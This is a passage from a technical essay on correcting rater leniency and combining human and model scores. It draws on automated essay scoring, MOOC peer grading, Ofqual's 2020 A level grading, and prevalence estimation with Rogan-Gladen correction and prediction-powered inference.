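The constant *a* corrects the offset, and *b* and *c* account for both the slopes and the weights. *Improved methods of combining forecasts* compared ways of building such combinations, using forecasts of quarterly hog prices. The best method included a constant and fitted the weights to the data without forcing them to add up to 1.

The table applies three methods to the compressing rater. It assumes that true marks average 60 with an SD of 10, and that the analyst knows all the quantities exactly.

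| Method | MSE |
|---|---|
| Subtract 8, then weight 64/36 | 29.6 |
| Undo the slope, then weight by inverse variance | 39.0 |
| Regression: 1.9 + 0.47 × rater + 0.44 × model | 28.1 |

The regression is only slightly better than plain subtraction here. Extreme marks are partly luck, so some compression toward the average is desirable, and this rater happens to compress the marks by roughly the right amount. A slope below one therefore does not necessarily mean that stretching the marks will help.

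For the original rater, whose leniency is constant, the regression is 7.1 + 0.52 × rater + 0.29 × model. Its MSE is 18.7, compared with 23.0 for the weighted average. The gain comes from using the average quality of the essays as a third piece of evidence.

This also shows why analysts shouldn't calibrate two scores separately and then average them. Suppose that after subtraction the rater and the model both put an essay at 80. Calibrating each score separately, so that essays with a given score have true marks that average that score, lowers the rater's mark to 74.7 and the model's to 72.2. Using both marks together gives an estimated true mark of 76.3, which is higher than either because each judge's independent evidence makes it less likely that the other's high mark was luck. No weighted average of 74.7 and 72.2 can reach 76.3. Satopää and colleagues make the general point that a weighted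 average is not the optimal way to combine calibrated estimates.

Regression needs more expert marks than subtraction does. With 10 expert-marked essays, its expected MSE in the original example is about 27, slightly worse than the 26 from subtracting the estimated offset and taking a plain average. With 50 essays it falls to about 20.

### What a ceiling destroys

No regression can recover information that the rater's scores have lost. If the scale stops at 100, a rater who is 8 points too lenient gives 100 to both an essay worth 92 and one worth 98. Subtracting 8 puts both at 92. Converting the scores to ranks does not help either, because the two essays are tied.

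Essays at the ceiling also distort the correction for all the others. An essay worth 98 that receives 100 looks like only 2 points of leniency, so the estimated offset will be too small if the expert sample contains many such essays. In a regression that predicts true scores, these essays pull up the top end of the line and make it too steep. A large share of a dataset can be at the ceiling, as with the news-summary raters who mostly gave 7s out of 7.

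For these essays, the rater's score means only "about 92 or better." The analyst can treat them as a separate category, have experts mark a sample, and use the model's scores to rank them. The model then supplies nearly all the information about which of these essays are better, so its calibration at the top of the scale matters more than its average accuracy.

Leniency concentrated just below a pass mark, as on the Regents exams, is another case that a straight line cannot fit.

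### Essay scores and computed text features

Testing companies have combined human and computer scores for years. *Scoring the TOEFL Independent Essay Automatically* (Powers, 2011) reports that in July 2009 a computer replaced one of the two human raters on one of the two writing tasks in the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The computer measures features of the text, such as the number of grammatical errors per word.

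Haberman and Qian (2007), in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate*, worked out the combination with the lowest MSE, known as the best linear predictor. It is a weighted average of two numbers: the human score, and the human score that a regression predicts from the text features. The weights depend on two quantities:

- *r*, the reliability of the human score, meaning the share of its variance that reflects true differences between essays;
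- *R*², the share of the variance in true scores that the features explain.

The weight on the human score works out as

*w* = *r*(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *rR*²)

The weight *w* is zero if the features explain everything. If they explain nothing, *w* equals *r* and the prediction from the features is the average score. The combined score then follows Kelley's formula, an older rule that pulls unreliable scores toward the mean.

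Suppose the human score has a reliability of 0.7 and the features explain 60% of the variance in true scores. The weight on the human score is then 0.48. If the rater gives an essay a 5 and the features predict a 4, the combined score is about 4.5. The remaining error is 21% of the true-score variance, compared with 30% under Kelley's formula. Adding the features reduces the error by about three-quarters as much as adding a second human rater would.

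Haberman, Yao and Sinharay (2015), in *Prediction of true test scores from observed item scores and ancillary data*, applied the method to the writing sections of the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and found that it could make scores substantially more reliable. They estimated the size of the errors from people who had taken a test more than once, and adjusted for how these people differ from typical test takers.

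The relationship between text features and human scores can vary between groups, but the same scoring rule normally has to apply to everyone. In the example above, suppose the features predict one group's human scores 0.4 points too low. With 52% of the weight on the features, that group's combined scores will be about 0.2 points too low. Yao, Haberman and Zhang therefore add a penalty that grows with the square of such group differences in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores* (2019). The penalty reduces the differences but somewhat increases the MSE. Raising the human weight to 70% in the example would cut the group's shortfall to 0.12 points but raise the leftover error from 21% to 25%.

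The same researchers' *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019) tested both versions on the TOEFL, the GRE and Praxis Core, a test of academic skills for future teachers. Machine features improved the predictions, and the penalty reduced the group differences. However, the penalty measures those differences against human scores, so if the raters are more lenient toward one group, it helps to preserve that leniency.

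### A true score that includes leniency

The best linear predictor estimates a "true score", which is the average score an essay would get from unlimited human raters. This average is not the reference standard, so the predictor does not need expert scores. Haberman (2011), in *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test*, discusses two such targets: the expected rater score on the essays a person actually wrote, and the expected rater score on the essays the person would write for an equivalent test. The second is closer to general writing ability, but both are averages over raters.

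Suppose every rater in the pool scores 8 points too high. The regression's predictions will also be 8 points too high, because it was fitted to human scores, and so will any weighted average of the human score and the prediction. Haberman and Qian's method reduces random error but not the shared leniency.

Double scoring, in which two raters score the same essay, measures how much raters differ from each other. The formula needs this measurement for *r*, but it does not reveal the problem. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) recommends at least 1,000 double-scored responses for this measurement, or perhaps 500 if the two raters' scores correlate above 0.65. Its method assumes that rater error is random and averages zero.

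Loukina and colleagues use this estimate of rater error to judge automated scoring systems. Their measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), is the share of true-score variance that a system explains. In a simulation with 10,000 responses, one system explained 80% of this variance. When its scores were compared directly with human scores, it appeared to explain between 43% and 71%, depending on how well the raters agreed. The PRMSE estimates ranged from 76% to 82%.

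PRMSE works well for random error, but it is higher for a model that is as lenient as the raters. The unbiased model from the start of this section has an error SD of 8, and the true scores have an SD of 10. Against raters who are all 8 points too high, its PRMSE is −0.28, which is worse than giving every essay the raters' average mark. An equally noisy model that is also 8 points too high gets 0.36, so a company that chose between the two by PRMSE would pick the lenient one.

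Analysts can combine the two approaches by using double scoring to set the weights, estimating the pool's offset from a small expert sample, and subtracting that offset from the combined score.

### Peer grades in online courses

Large online courses have students grade each other, which produces many raters with only a few grades each. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) studied 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a course on human-computer interaction. Four classmates graded each submission, and the course used the median of their grades.

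The researchers modeled each grade as the submission's true score, plus the grader's bias, plus random error whose size depends on the grader's reliability. The program estimates the true scores together with each grader's bias and reliability, similar to the Dawid-Skene model. To test the models, the researchers repeatedly drew four grades for submissions that many students had graded (about 160 students each, on average) and compared the estimates with the mean of all the grades for each submission. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) in percentage points.

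| Method | RMSE, first run | RMSE, second run | Within 10 points, first run | Within 10 points, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 | 81% | 88% |
| Model with grader bias only | 5.42 | 4.84 | 92% | 96% |
| Model with bias and reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 | 94% | 96% |
| Reliability tied to the grader's own grade | 5.30 | 4.73 | 95% | 97% |

The bias model accounts for about 95% of the improvement, and separate reliabilities add almost nothing. As in the essay example, removing offsets matters much more than refining weights. Piech and colleagues found that four or five grades from each student are too few to estimate that student's reliability as a grader, and that reliability estimates started to help noticeably only when students graded more than ten assignments.

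Some of the improvement comes from changes other than correcting bias. The models also replace the median with something closer to a mean, and use the overall distribution of grades to pull extreme estimates toward the average. If errors follow a bell curve, switching from the median of four grades to their mean would by itself cut the RMSE by about 8%. The comparison does not separate these effects.

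The method also doesn't correct leniency that graders share, because it assumes that their biases average zero. The test used the students' consensus as the truth instead of staff grades. An earlier estimate for the course found that 43% of submissions had received grades more than 10 points from the staff's, while only 19% of the median grades in the first run were that far from the students' consensus. The two figures may not describe the same submissions, and staff make errors too, but the difference suggests that students differed from the staff partly in the same ways. Piech and colleagues attribute such differences to ambiguities in the grading instructions. They suggest that staff grades could help train the model, which would make it possible to estimate the students' common offset.

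Assuming a single bias per grader is also too simple. Students graded toward the middle, inflating weak work and marking down strong work. The best students marked the worst submissions down significantly, and the weakest students inflated the best ones. Students who rushed their grading were unreliable and slightly lenient. Biases were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.33 from one assignment to the next, so an earlier offset is a weak guide to the current one. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018) also points out that fair and careful grading may not be in a student's interest if it takes effort and students care about doing better than their peers.

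### Joint models of human and automatic scores

In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) point out that analysts can treat AI scores as additional ratings alongside human ones. They note that item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, can correct for problems such as drift in a rater's standards. When they compared human scores with those of a small language model, they found signs that the differences varied with the essay topic. If so, a single offset for the language model would be wrong for some topics.

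Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, take a different approach for tests with many short answers. Their aim is to estimate a student's ability immediately, before any human has scored the answers, so that an adaptive test can choose the next question. The model has two layers. The first gives the probability *p* that a human would score the student's answer as correct, given the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The second gives the automatic scorer's error rates. Together they imply that

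chance of an automatic "correct" = (1 − false-rejection rate) × *p* + false-approval rate × (1 − *p*)

This is the formula for a model that learns from a lenient rater, applied to all of a student's answers. If the automatic scorer often approves incorrect answers, someone who ignored its errors would overestimate the ability of weak students.

One version of the model keeps the error rates constant, and another lets them vary with ability, so it can represent an automatic scorer that is more lenient with weak students than with strong ones. Bengs and colleagues tested both versions in simulations and on eight reading questions from PISA 2012, an international test of 15-year-olds. In their models, automatic scoring errors affected the ability estimates less than in a model that ignored those errors.

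The human score is the gold standard in both versions, so lenient human scorers would still make every student look more able. Correcting for that would require a third layer for the human scorers' own error rates, and expert scores for some of the answers to estimate those rates.

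## Keeping the human ranking and the model's scale

Analysts must estimate the size of a rater's leniency to subtract it, but they can use the rater's ranking without that estimate. If a rater marks every essay 8 points too high, the essays stay in the right order. Analysts can therefore take the order from people and the level of the scores from a model. Researchers have tried this on reading difficulty and on counting dots, and England's exam regulator used a version of it to calculate A level grades in 2020.

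### What a ranking removes

Suppose a rater compares two essays of quality *s*₁ and *s*₂, and adds the same leniency *c* to both. The difference the rater sees is

(*s*₁ + *c*) − (*s*₂ + *c*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂

Leniency cancels out in the ranking, even when every rater in the pool shares it. A rater who compresses the scale also keeps the order, apart from random error.

However, a ranking contains no information about level. Thirty excellent essays and thirty terrible ones both produce a list from 1 to 30, so the level must come from another source.

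A rater who is more lenient toward some essays than others can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a long essay deserves 60 and a short one 64, but the rater adds 8 points to long essays and only 2 to short ones. The long essay then gets 68 and the short one 66. The same thing happens when two teachers, one more lenient than the other, mark separate piles and someone sorts all the marks together. Each teacher may rank their own pile correctly, but the lenient teacher's pupils end up too high in the combined list.

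### Aggregate-then-Calibrate

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, combine a human ranking with a model's scores in two stages. In the aggregation stage, raters compare pairs of items, and a statistical model assumes that

chance that rater *u* puts item *i* above item *j* = *F*(*γ*ᵤ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the items' scores, *γ*ᵤ is the rater's reliability, and *F* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If *F* is the logistic curve and the two scores differ by 1, a rater with reliability 2 orders the items correctly 88% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

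A program estimates the items' scores and the raters' reliabilities together, so more consistent raters have more influence. It then sorts the items by score and keeps only the order. Reliability here largely means agreement with the consensus, so raters who all favor long texts would look reliable.

The calibration stage adjusts the model's scores so that they never fall as the human ranking rises, while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. This is isotonic regression, which also appeared above as a way to repair a model's probabilities. Xie and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean bringing scores into line with the ranking, not matching probabilities to frequencies.

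Suppose people rank four essays A, B, C, D from worst to best.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 52 | 60 | 55 | 71 |
| Combined score | 52 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 71 |

The model scores B above C, but people rank them the other way round. The method replaces both scores with their average, 57.5. Since 57.5 lies between 52 and 71, no conflict remains. If the model had given D only 56, the average of B and C would have exceeded D's score, and B, C and D would all have received 57.

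The combined scores never contradict the human order, but they can tie items that people ranked differently, as with C and B, where people thought C was better. When people and the model agree on the order, the human judgments don't change the model's scores. When they disagree completely, every item gets the model's average score.

Whether the change helps depends on whether the human or the model ranked the two essays correctly. If B deserves 55 and C deserves 60, the projection reduces the model's total squared error on the two essays from 50 to 12.5. If the model's scores were exactly right, the projection raises the total from 0 to 12.5.

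Xie and colleagues prove that the projection brings the model's scores closer to the truth whenever the human order is entirely correct and the scores violate it. Assuming an entirely correct order is reasonable for a few well-separated items but very demanding for hundreds, because a single misplaced pair breaks the assumption.

### Results on texts and dots

The reading-level dataset has 490 documents with known reading levels. The original project collected 12,728 comparisons from 624 people, but for this test the researchers simulated the comparisons and made the model's scores by adding errors to the true levels. They then tried seven ways of building the human ranking, five of which weight raters by reliability.

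The table shows four of the seven. Rank agreement is Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The model alone had an error of 29.00 and a rank agreement of 0.399.

| Method for the human ranking | Error, human scores alone | Error, combined | Rank agreement, human scores alone | Rank agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA-G (weights raters) | 8.66 | 8.12 | 0.375 | 0.410 |
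| CrowdBT (weights raters) | 8.30 | 7.56 | 0.354 | 0.399 |
| Thurstone (equal weights) | 8.94 | 8.03 | 0.338 | 0.373 |
| Bradley-Terry-Luce (equal weights) | 7.76 | 8.10 | 0.340 | 0.373 |

The combination had a much lower error than the model with all seven methods, and a lower error than the human scores with six. With the seventh, Bradley-Terry-Luce, the human scores alone had a lower error than the combination, although the paper's table highlights the combined result as the best of the three.

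The reported errors appear to be mean squared errors, although an appendix defines them as square roots. For one method in the other dataset, the distributions of estimated and true scores are 64.5 apart and the reported error is 4,220, close to 64.5 squared.

The human rankings in this test were worse than the model's own ranking and far from the perfect order that the theorem requires, so the theorem can't explain the large improvement over the model. The improvement may instead come from averaging. A ranking that often conflicts with noisy scores causes a lot of averaging, which pulls extreme scores toward the middle. Shrinking the model's scores toward their mean, without any human ranking, would show how much of the gain comes from this pull.

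Ties also explain why the combined scores agreed with the true order better than the human ranking they came from, because a wrongly ordered pair no longer counts as a mistake once it becomes a tie.

The human scores were also at a disadvantage, because comparisons alone don't determine a scale and the researchers had to impose one. Stretching the HRA-G scores to the true range of reading levels reduced the distance between their distribution and the true one from 2.25 to 1.44. The combination still did better, at 0.84, even though the stretching used the true minimum and maximum, which nobody would normally know.

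The second dataset has real human judgments. About 300 people made 8,700 comparisons of 30 images by the number of dots in them. They saw the original images, while a simple image-processing program counted dots in blurred or partly hidden versions.

Using the human ranking reduced the program's squared error from 11.75 to between 9.59 and 10.24, depending on how the researchers built the ranking. In the best case, the typical error fell from about 3.4 dots to 3.1. Rank agreement rose from 0.923 to as much as 0.943. Taking the order from people's rankings also worked better than taking it from their numerical estimates, which supports the idea that people compare more reliably than they score.

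This setting favors human judgment because the researchers deliberately hid information from the program. Weighting raters by reliability made little difference here. Agreement with the truth was 0.917 for the equal-weight rankings and 0.894 to 0.922 for the weighted ones.

Xie and colleagues also compared their method with three others that combine preferences. Those three had squared errors of around 4,000, which suggests that their scores were never on the scale of dot counts, so comparing squared errors is not very informative. Their rank agreement was 0.923 to 0.940, close to the new method's.

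In another test, the researchers damaged the human ranking by reversing pairs. The results worsened gradually up to about 400 reversals. They collapsed beyond about 500, and the combined scores became nearly identical.

### An offset in the model survives

Replacing each score in a group with the group's average doesn't change their total. In the worked case, the four scores add up to 238 both before and after the projection, so the mean stays at 59.5.

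If the model marks every essay 8 points too low, every combined score will also be 8 points too low. If the model learned its scale from lenient raters and marks every essay 8 points too high, the combined scores will be too high by the same amount. The human ranking can correct errors in how the model orders the essays, such as a tendency to overrate long answers, but not an error in the overall level of its scores.

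The dot counts are consistent with this. The distance between the distributions of estimated and true counts was 2.53 before the projection and 2.53 to 2.55 after it, as expected if the program's counts were generally too low or too high.

The paper's theory appears more optimistic. Its bound on the error includes a term for the model's bias,

2‖*ν*‖² / *n*

where *ν* lists the bias on each of the *n* items and ‖*ν*‖² is the sum of the squared biases. A remark in the paper says that this contribution "decays as 1/n after projection". That is true only if the sum of squared biases stays fixed as the number of items grows, for example because the model misjudges the same ten items however many others there are.

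A constant offset behaves differently. If every item has a bias of *c*, the sum is *nc*², and the term becomes

2*nc*² / *n* = 2*c*²

The number of items cancels, so an offset of 8 points makes the term 128 whether there are ten essays or ten million. The actual error from the offset is 64 per essay in both cases.

The analyst can correct the offset by estimating it from a small expert sample and subtracting it, as with any other numerical score. The result is the same whether the analyst subtracts it before or after the projection.

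### Why English teachers supplied grades and rankings

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's GCSE and A level exams in England because of the pandemic. Students usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and universities use A levels to select applicants. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award the grades.

Ofqual asked schools and colleges to submit, for each student in each subject, the grade the student would most likely have achieved and the student's rank among those with the same grade (Ofqual, 2020, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*). Schools submitted more than 5 million grades.

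Ofqual expected the grades to be lenient. Earlier studies had found that about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. In GCSE English in 2011, teachers' estimates would have put 77% of students at grade C or above, while 65% achieved it.

The same research suggested that teachers were better at ordering their students. Their estimates correlated with the actual grades at 0.76 to 0.85. Ofqual gives the example of a teacher who gets every grade wrong but the order right, predicting A*, A, B, C, D and E for six students who get A, B, C, D, E and U (ungraded). Rankings also made it possible to adjust grades finely, by moving only the lowest-ranked of a school's B students down to C instead of all of them.

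The teachers' grades were as lenient as Ofqual had feared. At A level, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. Such a forecast may be reasonable for any one student, but every year some students have a bad day, so the forecasts add up to results that no real cohort would achieve.

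Ofqual rejected the simplest correction, lowering all teachers' grades by the same amount, because schools differed in their leniency. Students at the most generous schools would have kept much of their advantage, while students of cautious teachers would have been put at a disadvantage. Predicting each student's grade from earlier exam results was not a good alternative either, because the correlation between earlier results and grades at A level is only 0.57 to 0.71, and the predictions would have overruled the teachers' rankings.

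### How the model set each school's grades

Ofqual compared 11 statistical approaches and chose the Direct Centre Performance model. ("Centre" is the exam system's word for a school or college.) For each subject, the model predicted how many of a school's students should get each grade:

1. Start with the share of the school's past students who achieved each grade or better. For A levels, the model used the previous three years.
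2. Use national data to predict the grades of those past students from their earlier exam results.
3. Make the same prediction for the 2020 students.
4. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.

The formula for each grade is

new share = past share + *r* × (prediction for 2020 students − prediction for past students)

where *r* is the proportion of students with earlier exam results on record, in whichever group has the lower proportion. The school's strengths and weaknesses remain in the past share, so the adjustment reflects only a change in its intake.

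In Ofqual's worked example, *r* is 0.89 and the 2020 students have somewhat better earlier results than their predecessors.

| Grade | School's past share | Prediction for past students | Prediction for 2020 students | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| B or above | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| C or above | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% |

The school then has 35 students to grade. The top three in the teachers' ranking get an A*, the next five an A, and the next nine a B. The model predicts that about 3% of students will be ungraded, so the student ranked last gets no grade. Finally, the exam boards spread the students in each grade across an artificial mark scale and moved the national grade boundaries slightly, so that the overall results matched a national prediction.

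This method relies on the human ranking much more than Aggregate-then-Calibrate does, because the model supplies only the set of grades and the ranking alone determines who gets which. In this class, placing a student ninth instead of eighth would have changed their grade from an A to a B. Aggregate-then-Calibrate has the model score each item, and that score can reduce the effect of a mistake in the ranking.

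The ranking also didn't remove all leniency. Schools ranked students within each grade, and the exam boards joined these lists into one, with all the A students above all the B students. If a lenient teacher and an accurate one taught the same subject at the same school, the lenient teacher's students would have been ranked too high unless the school reconciled the two teachers' standards. Because the school's total was fixed, their higher grades would have meant lower grades for the accurate teacher's students.

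A fixed total can also tempt schools to rank strategically. People worried that schools might rank private candidates, who had often studied elsewhere, below their own students. Ofqual therefore left private candidates out of the main calculation and fitted them into the ranking afterwards.

### Extra weight on teachers' grades in small groups

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few students have taken a subject. The model therefore gave teachers' grades more weight in small groups. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the historical data:

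*H* = 1 / (0.5 / current students + 0.5 / past students)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A class of 8 with 24 past students has an *H* of 12. A new course has no past students, so its *H* is zero however large the class is.

When *H* was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. When it was above 15, teachers' grades had no weight. In between, their weight was (15 − *H*)/10, so for the class of 8 the predicted distribution was 30% teachers' grades and 70% statistical model.

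Ofqual had also considered a formula based on statistical precision, which gives teachers' grades a weight of 6/(*H* + 6).

| Group size (*H*) | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on teachers' grades, precision formula | 55% | 43% | 33% | 29% | 17% |
| Weight on teachers' grades, rule used | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Under the precision formula, the weight never reaches zero, so even large groups would have kept some of their teachers' leniency. The rule in use removed all leniency from large groups but left all of it in the smallest ones.

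This mattered mainly at A level. In the 2019 data, 18.5% of A level students were in groups with an *H* of 15 or less. In the GCSE subjects that adopted the new grading system first, including English and mathematics, the figure was 0.8%.

Ofqual simulated the effect before the grades arrived, assuming teachers would move 30% of the students at each grade up one grade. In the simulation, the small-group rule raised the share of A level grades at A or above by 0.9 percentage points overall, but grades rose far more in some subjects with many small classes. The share of A* grades rose by 5.9 percentage points in German and 12.6 in Russian.

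Ofqual could have kept the national totals down by grading everyone a little more harshly, but that would have lowered the grades of students in large groups to offset the leniency in small ones. It accepted the inflation instead, and the share of A level grades at A or above in the calculated results was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

### The rankings in the accuracy tests

Ofqual tested the model by predicting 2019 grades from earlier years' results and comparing the predictions with the actual grades. In 51 of 55 A level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. At GCSE, 12 of 22 subjects reached that level. English language, English literature and mathematics were at 99% or above.

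No teachers' rankings existed for 2019, so the researchers ranked each school's students by their marks in the 2019 exams. Those same marks determined the grades to be predicted. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted a school's grade distribution, but it assumed a perfect ranking. Ofqual states this assumption when it compares the model's accuracy with the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

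Suppose half of a school's students deserve a B or above, the model predicts this share exactly, and the teachers' ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking the exam would have produced. If the scores behind both rankings follow a bell curve, a rough calculation puts about 20% of the students on the wrong side of the B boundary. None would be on the wrong side if the ranking came from the exam itself, as it did in Ofqual's test.

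Exams are imperfect too, so not all of that 20% would be the teachers' mistakes. Even so, the published accuracy is best read as the most the method could achieve with perfect rankings, rather than as an estimate of how accurate the 2020 grades were.

### The case against the calculated grades

Critics objected that the method made individual students' grades depend on their school's past results. If nobody at a school had achieved an A* in the subject for three years, and its 2020 intake improved as much as the one in the worked example, its predicted share of A* grades would be about 1.2%. In a class of 35, the top-ranked student gets an A* only if the share is at least 1.4%, so before the final national adjustment that student would get an A, no matter how strong their work or how confident their teacher. A school whose teaching had improved without any change in its intake would also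 have received its old results.

The process also treated small and large groups unequally. A lenient teacher with four students would have all their grades accepted, while an equally lenient teacher with forty would have them replaced. Ofqual answered that no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a very small group, so the teachers' grades were the best evidence available.

Ofqual defended the method as a whole as fairer between schools, because without a correction a student's grade would have depended on how generously the school had graded. The model's errors did not favor schools that had inflated their grades, and Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social or demographic group. It also pointed out that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and that dissatisfied students could sit an exam in the autumn.

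Those points mostly concern groups. A method can be right on average for every school and social group and still give many individuals the wrong grade. Even a one-grade error matters to a student whose university place depends on that grade.

### The higher of two grades

The public lacked confidence in the calculated grades. Later in August 2020 the policy changed, and each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. For most students, this was the teacher's grade.

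Taking the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade restored all the leniency the model had removed, because the model could raise a teacher's grade but not lower it. If teachers' grades put 13.9% of A level results at A* and 65% at B or above, the final figures had to be at least that high.

Taking the higher of two judges' scores gives lenient results on average, even when neither judge is lenient. The essay rater marks 8 points too high on average, with an error SD of 6, and the model is right on average, with an error SD of 8.

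| Final mark | Average error | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's mark | 8.0 points too high | 100 |
| Average of the two | 4.0 points too high | 41 |
| Higher of the two | 9.2 points too high | 116 |
| Higher of the two, after subtracting the rater's leniency | 4.0 points too high | 50 |

The higher mark is worse than the lenient rater's mark alone. Even after the correction, it is 4 points too high on average, because choosing the higher mark selects whichever judge's random error is more favorable.

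The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. In the running example, the rater passes 40% of bad answers, and the discriminating model puts 12.5% of them in its top group. If the two judges' errors are independent, accepting every answer that either one favors lets through 47.5% of the bad ones.

The rule met the objection about individuals, since a school's past results could no longer lower a student's grade below the one their teacher gave. But it left the differences between schools in place. Students of generous teachers kept the full benefit, while students of cautious teachers gained only if the model gave them a higher grade.

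### What Ofqual found in 2021

In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but most of the relationships between grades and the characteristics of students and schools had barely changed. They concluded that teachers had not introduced any substantial bias.

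There were some small differences. At A level, the gap between boys and girls narrowed. Grades rose slightly more at independent schools and among students from the most deprived areas. Low-performing schools had larger increases, probably because students who would already have earned top grades had no room to rise.

Small groups received slightly more generous grades than large ones, after allowing for subject and type of school. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers of small groups had less stable past data to base their judgments on. If so, the original model left teachers' grades uncorrected in the groups where they were a little more lenient.

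Leniency also varied by subject. Grades rose most in subjects with a large share of coursework, perhaps because teachers relied on coursework marks, which are usually students' best. Lowering grades by the same amount in every subject would therefore have been too harsh in some and too lenient in others.

Teachers' grades followed students' earlier exam results slightly more closely than exam grades had. That could mean that teachers filtered out the luck of the exam day, or that they relied too much on students' past records.

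The evaluation suggests that leniency was more even than Ofqual had feared in 2020, but it covers only the characteristics the researchers could measure. It would not identify a school that was unusually generous for some other reason, and much of the variation in grades remained unexplained. No student had both a teacher's grade and a summer 2020 exam result, so the researchers could not determine how many individual grades were right, or whether the teachers' rankings were as reliable as the model assumed.

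## Estimating a pass rate with a small expert sample

In 2020 Ofqual had no exam results from that summer, so it set the level of grades mainly from schools' past results. When experts can judge even a small sample of the current items, analysts can estimate the level directly. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the expert sample to measure how often raters wrongly pass items and how often they wrongly reject them. Prediction-powered inference uses it to measure only the net error, the difference between wrong passes and wrong rejections, which is enough to correct a pass rate.

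### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let *s* be the true share of good answers, *a* the rater's pass rate on good answers, and *f* the false-approval rate. Then

pass rate = *a* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (pass rate − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

In the running example, this is (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The same inversion recovers a true probability from a model trained on a lenient rater's verdicts.

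The correction becomes unstable as the false-approval rate approaches the pass rate on good answers, because its denominator shrinks toward zero. The table keeps the true share of good answers at 60% and the pass rate on good answers at 95%.

| True false-approval rate | Observed pass rate | Estimate if *f* is 5 points too low | Estimate if *f* is exact | Estimate if *f* is 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
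| 40% | 73% | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 85% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 85% | 91% | 73% | 60% | 20% |

An estimate of the false-approval rate from an expert sample of 100 answers is often off by more than 5 points. If the true rate were 85% and the estimate were 92%, the estimated share of good answers would be −33%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative result whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false-positive rate.

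Even small error rates matter when what is being counted is rare. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reanalyzed a COVID antibody survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. The test had flagged 3 of 371 samples known to be negative, which suggests that false positives could account for about half of the survey's positives. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to about 0.8%, and allowing for uncertainty in the error rates widens the interval to 0.20% to 3.50%.

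A labeler can miss violations and still overstate how common they are. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), if 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a labeler that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content overstates the violation rate by 90%. Once violations exceed about 1% of content, the same labeler understates the rate.

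### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need separate error rates. Its estimate is

model's average over all items − model's average error on the expert sample

Suppose a model's probabilities average 63% over 10,000 answers. Experts judge a random 100 of these, and the model's average on those 100 is 4 points higher than the share the experts find good. The estimate is 63 − 4 = 59%.

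The estimate is unbiased because the model's average error on a random sample equals, in expectation, its average error over all items. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated or its errors depend on the item, as long as its training data did not include the expert sample. A lenient rater's verdicts can replace the model's probabilities.

If *n* items have only a model score and *m* others also have an expert label, the variance of the estimate is

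(variance of the model's scores) / *n* + (variance of the model's errors) / *m*

The average of the model's errors does not affect the estimate's variance. A model that scores every answer exactly 20 points too high causes no loss of precision, but an erratic model causes a large loss even if it is right on average. Since *m* is small, the expert sample usually contributes nearly all the variance.

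*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) shows that extra model labels quickly stop helping. It estimates what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labeled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as 19 more human-labeled queries would have. Adding Sonnet's judgments of only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision.

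### When lenient raters label the sample

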